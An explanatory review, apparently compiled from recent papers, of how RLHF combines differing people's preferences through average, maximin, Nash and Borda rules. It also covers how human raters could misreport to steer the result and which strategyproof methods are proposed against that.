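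This result doesn't show that people would like the statements better. The score comes from the same kind of model that guided the search, and text made of common phrases may have a low perplexity for everyone. Blair and Larson separately compared the model's scores with 42 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model read more of each person's opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low. The original Habermas Machine also used a different language model, which may explain its poor score.

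A second experiment does change the rule while holding individual rewards fixed, although the individuals are simulated. Each statement is four tokens long, with three options per token, so there are 81 possible statements. The experiment compares two policies. One always gives the statement with the highest total reward, and the other picks a statement at random, with probabilities set to maximise the product of the individuals' expected rewards.

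Blair and Larson then asked whether any subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability. If 30% of people always lose, for example, they would gain from controlling 30% of the answers. As the simulated preferences became more polarised, subgroups could improve on the utilitarian policy by larger amounts, but they could never improve on the Nash lottery.

A theorem guarantees the second result, so the experiment mainly illustrates how large the utilitarian shortfall can become. It also suggests looking for differences between rules in polarised groups and with policies that can vary their answers. The 2022 test, by contrast, selected a single statement each time and included many questions on which everyone agreed.

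### One preference model and two rules

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) compares ways to choose among many sampled responses using a single model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Two of them are Borda and the equilibrium that Nash learning from human feedback also targets. Borda's win rates were close to the equilibrium's on all three datasets.

This comparison uses the same predictions for both rules, but they are predictions for people in general. If the preference model mostly reflects what makes an answer better for nearly everyone, both rules will select the same good answers. The result therefore can't show how either rule would treat a minority.

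The same paper reports a win rate of 68.0% for the equilibrium method and 64.0% for picking the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the two methods also use different predictors.

### Three welfare functions in two-player games

A much larger comparison comes from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,535 scenarios to test whether AI models cooperate when the stakes are high. In each scenario, two players choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. The researchers picked the best outcome using three different rules. The first maximizes the total payoff, the second maximizes the lower of the two players' payoffs, and the third maximizes the product of the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs. All three rules gave the same outcome in 90% of scenarios.

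The rules gave different results only in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total payoff is 6 whether one or both swerve. The lowest payoff is 3 if both swerve and 1 if only one does, and the products are 9 and 5, so the rules that maximize the lowest payoff or the product both select the outcome in which both swerve. Since 379 scenarios were games of Chicken, the rules must have given different results in roughly 40% of them.

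The 90% figure reflects the mix of games in the benchmark more than the rules. The researchers chose symmetric games, in which neither player has a lasting disadvantage, and most have an outcome that is good for both. Including more games like Chicken would have lowered the figure. Each game also has only two players, so neither can be in a minority. The payoffs came from GPT-5.1, which wrote the scenarios to fit each game's structure, rather than from predictions of real people's approval.

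### Why PRISM has not settled the question

PRISM links each participant's answers, so it seems well suited to comparing the rules, but existing studies have varied other things. Sana and colleagues varied the weight of each rater. They used six aggregation methods, including Borda and Copeland, only to rank the finished models. All six ranked the model trained on the representative panel first, so its lead didn't depend on which of these methods was used. The study didn't test how training on a different rule affects a model.

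The 2026 proposal *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* has a more suitable structure. It first learns a small set of reward functions shared by all annotators and a set of weights for each annotator, and only later selects a jury from them. Researchers could stop after the first stage, keep the individual reward models, and train one policy under each rule.

When rewards are linear in features, researchers could estimate the effect on each person without asking anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this for pooled training and the utilitarian policy by applying each person's reward weights to the difference between the two models' average features. The same calculation would work for any two rules, and it would show who is worse off after a change as well as how the average changes. Its accuracy depends entirely on the estimated weights, so it would give wrong results for people whose preferences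 the reward model gets wrong.

Real ratings would be better evidence, but the ones needed aren't in PRISM. Its participants judged answers to their own prompts, so the data rarely contain several people's ratings of the same response, and none of the participants has seen what a newly trained policy would write. A convincing test would need new participants who disagree with one another, all rating the same answers from policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. No published experiment appears to have compared the average, the minimum, the product and Borda in this way.

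## How people could misreport to steer the result

A rater who knows how developers combine ratings may get a result they prefer by reporting false ratings. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain this way, whatever the others report.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the outcome or someone will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

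The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise or how easy they are to spot. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where voting against your favourite in a majority vote can't help you. Asking for ratings instead of rankings doesn't prevent misreporting, because a more general theorem of Gibbard's covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance, including taking the average, minimum or product of the ratings.

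Some rules remove the incentive to misreport if we assume people have only certain kinds of preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with a single response whose true ratings from three people are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The mean is 5. If the first person reports 0, the mean falls to 4, closer to their true rating of 3. The median is 6 either way. Misreporting can never move the median closer to a person's true rating, so the median is strategyproof for people who care only about how close the result is to their own rating.

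Raters of a chatbot are more likely to care about which response wins, and in that case they can manipulate the median too. Suppose one person rates response X at 0.6 and response Y at 0.5, a second rates them at 0.4 and 0.65, and a third rates them at 0.9 and 0.7. Y has the higher median, 0.65 against 0.6. If the first person reports 1 for X, its median rises to 0.9 and X wins.

### One manipulation for each rule

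Suppose the ten people in the earlier table report their rewards for the four responses directly to the rule. Under each rule, a few false reports can change the winner. The last three columns show how much this changes each person's true reward.

| Rule | Who misreports | Winner | Each of the seven | Each of the two | The last person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The two | A becomes B | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
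| Maximin | One of the seven | C becomes D | +0.41 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Nash | The last person | B becomes C | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Borda | The two and the last person | D becomes A | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Under the average, the pair reports 1 for B and 0 for everything else, which raises B's average to 0.755 and lowers A's to 0.640. Either member misreporting alone would also have made B win, by 0.705 to 0.670.

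The majority can exaggerate as well. If all ten people report 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, each option's average is its share of first choices, and D wins with 0.70. The averages then no longer reflect strength of preference, which was the main reason for using this rule.

Under maximin, one member of the majority can make D win by reporting 0.04 for A, B and C, and the true 0.91 for D. The lowest reward is then 0.04 for each of A, B and C, and 0.05 for D. The liar has pretended to be the worst-off person, and the three people who really are badly off lose the rule's protection. Adding more honest people with the same preferences as these ten wouldn't help, because the minimums would stay the same.

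Under the Nash rule, the last person can make C win by reporting 0 for everything else, because the products for A, B and D are then zero. A floor on rewards can make this lie backfire. With a floor of 0.05, A would win, and the last person would get 0.10 instead of the 0.30 they would have got by reporting honestly.

Under Borda, people can't exaggerate amounts, but they can still misreport their order of preference. The three people outside the majority can't make B win, because it would get only 16 points even if they all ranked it first. They can make A win by moving it from third, where they truly rank it, to first. This raises A's score from 17 to 23, ahead of D's 21. All three have to take part, since two would only produce a tie. The winner's true average rises from 0.662 to 0.700, so a successful lie isn't always bad for the group.

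Three of the seven could make D win again if each moved A down one place. But if all seven overreacted by ranking the responses D, B, C, A and the other three voted honestly, B would win by 22 points to 21.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport even if nobody announces a Borda count, because pooled reward models rank options in the same order as one.

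### When reports train a predictor

In the design by Conitzer and colleagues, people's reports train an individual reward model, and the social choice rule uses only that model's predictions. A false report also affects the predictions for people with similar features, and it may barely change the predictions for the person who made it.

Suppose the seven have the same recorded features, so the model predicts their average reported reward for each of them. After one of them reports 0.04 for A, B and C, the model predicts 0.78 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.43 for C for all seven. C still has the highest minimum, now 0.43, so the lie that worked under maximin fails. The lie under the Nash rule also fails if the last person shares features with the pair, because averaging the three people's reports leaves no zeros and B still wins.

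One person's influence can also grow when their group makes up a larger share of the simulated population than of the raters. In the college admissions example, low-income students were 5% of raters but 30% of the simulated population. With 100 raters, if one of the five low-income students lowers a rating by 1, the population average falls by 0.06, compared with 0.01 if all raters counted equally.

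This also gives raters a reason to lie about their features. If one of the other 95 raters falsely claimed a low income, lowering their rating by 1 would lower the average by 0.05 instead of about 0.007. Conitzer and colleagues also mention the risk that people participate several times using different accounts, which matters for feedback collected over the internet.

If a predictor learns structure that people share, one person's false report may even affect predictions for people with different preferences. In Zhong and colleagues' method, every party's comparisons help determine the directions that all parties' rewards share. Their guarantees assume that nobody reports strategically.

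Raters who only compare responses can't report a reward of 0.04, but they can exaggerate by being unnaturally consistent. Someone who slightly prefers one kind of answer might honestly choose it 60% of the time. If they choose it every time, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a much stronger preference. Raters would find it harder to fake being badly off, because comparisons don't determine the level of anyone's rewards.

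### Strategyproof RLHF and its cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who label comparisons as if they had preferences other than their own. It proves that such raters can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method, even with unlimited data.

In one example for MaxMin-RLHF, two raters judge responses with two features. Response $a$ has features $(0.5, 0.5)$ and response $b$ has $(0.75, 0)$. The first rater cares only about the first feature, with weights $(1, 0)$, and the second weights both features at 0.5. If both report honestly, the lowest reward is 0.5 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so the method chooses $a$. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights $(1, -1)$, their apparent reward for $a$ falls to 0. The method then chooses $b$,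 which raises the first rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

A single liar can also eliminate almost all the welfare the utilitarian method would otherwise achieve. In the paper's construction, the liar claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting policy provides that feature at the expense of everyone else's reward. This happens because the liar can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. Scaling each person's weights to the same length would block this lie when there are more than two raters, but it would also hide real differences in how much people care.

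Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $M$ raters can, in the worst case, achieve as little as $1/M$ of the best possible average reward. To see why, suppose each of ten people has a different favourite response worth 1 to them, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has an average of 0.99, while each favourite averages about 0.1. An extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that use chance shows that a strategyproof method must follow one person's ranking, choose from a fixed pair of responses, or pick at random between such rules. Following any one person leads to that person's favourite, and a fixed pair will usually leave out the shared second choice.

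The paper's own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by restricting the problem. Like Pessimistic Nash Welfare, it computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, meaning the weights that make the rater's choices most probable, and builds a set of plausible weights around it. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median of each feature's weight across raters. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across these medians is highest.

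The crucial assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy raises a feature as far as possible when its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible when the median is negative. Each person's report is in effect a vote for more or less of each feature. Exaggerating a preference therefore doesn't change the policy, and misreporting its direction can hurt that person but never help them.

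With $n$ comparisons per rater, $d$ features and honest reports, the guarantees are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim c_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{lost average reward} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{M}} + c^* M\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $c_i$ is small if rater $i$'s comparisons cover everything a policy might do, and $c^*$ is small if all raters' comparisons cover what the best policy does. The method is only approximately strategyproof because estimation errors can leave a small incentive to lie, but four times as many comparisons halve the bound on the gain.

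The last term grows with the number of raters $M$, so keeping it constant when $M$ doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each person. That is unrealistic for a dataset like PRISM, which has about 19 comparisons per participant. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, since a chatbot's answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

The median also doesn't reflect how much a minority cares. Suppose seven people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and three give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23, so the utilitarian rule would reward the feature, but the median is −0.1, so this method would penalize it. The low-income students who need the Pell Grant would lose again. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. The paper's proof that the loss disappears in large groups relies on the median being close to the mean, which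 is reasonable for symmetric preferences but not for this population.

### Random choice, payments and changing weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler strategyproof procedure, random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. A person's report matters only if they are drawn, and in that case reporting truthfully gets them what they want. They also prove that, when rewards are linear in features, a single model can match or closely approach the procedure's average effect on everyone, so developers don't have to run a lottery.

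In the table of ten people, a random dictatorship would choose D 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The average reward would be 0.643, compared with 0.700 for A. Removing the incentive to misreport lowers the average reward only modestly here, but the loss can be much larger when a small group cares intensely.

By their analysis, ordinary pooled training is also strategyproof if people choose without error and the model picks between two responses with the probabilities its reward model predicts. This is compatible with the warning about Borda, which concerns a different kind of policy. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty nearly always gives the top-scoring response, so people can gain by misreporting to change which response scores highest.

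Payments can also discourage misreporting. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses mechanism design, the study of rules that give people good incentives, to make truthful reports optimal while still maximising a welfare function. In a standard payment scheme, each person pays for the loss that their report causes others. A member of the pair who lied to replace A with B would gain 0.20 but owe 0.65. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and this scheme also requires a way to convert approval into money.

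*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) instead adjusts each rater's weight as feedback arrives. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe its aim as identifying the most accurate rater over time. That makes sense for factual questions, but there may be no most accurate rater when people want different things. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) addresses the problem in services such as the navigation app Waze, where many users' reports on traffic and routes could repeatedly update a model.

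### Whether people actually do this

The best evidence comes from laboratory voting experiments. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had 144 people vote in groups of three on four options using Borda's rule. The winning option determined each person's payment. One person in each group knew the others' preferences. If the others voted honestly, that person could gain €1.50 by ranking their second choice last.

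31% of informed votes were honest, compared with 75% of uninformed ones. But many informed people lied to protect their second choice rather than to win their first. When they also knew how the others had actually voted, they took about half of their opportunities to get a better result. Without that knowledge, they successfully manipulated the result much less often.

The choice of rule also affects how honestly people report. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Under the mean, people made extreme proposals when they could easily see that doing so would help them. They were honest more often under a version of the median, though less often than theory predicted. The median version also gave better results for the group on average.

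RLHF raters usually know much less than the informed voters in these experiments. They don't see other people's answers, and a paid contractor may never use the finished model. A company or political group with a stake in the model's answers would have a stronger motive to misreport and could coordinate its members' reports. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance may reduce manipulation, but developers often can't guarantee that raters stay ignorant.

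No published study appears to measure how often RLHF raters misreport strategically. Such misreporting would be hard to detect because honest raters also give strange answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found systematic inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A filter like this could remove many honest raters and still miss a strategic rater who lies consistently.
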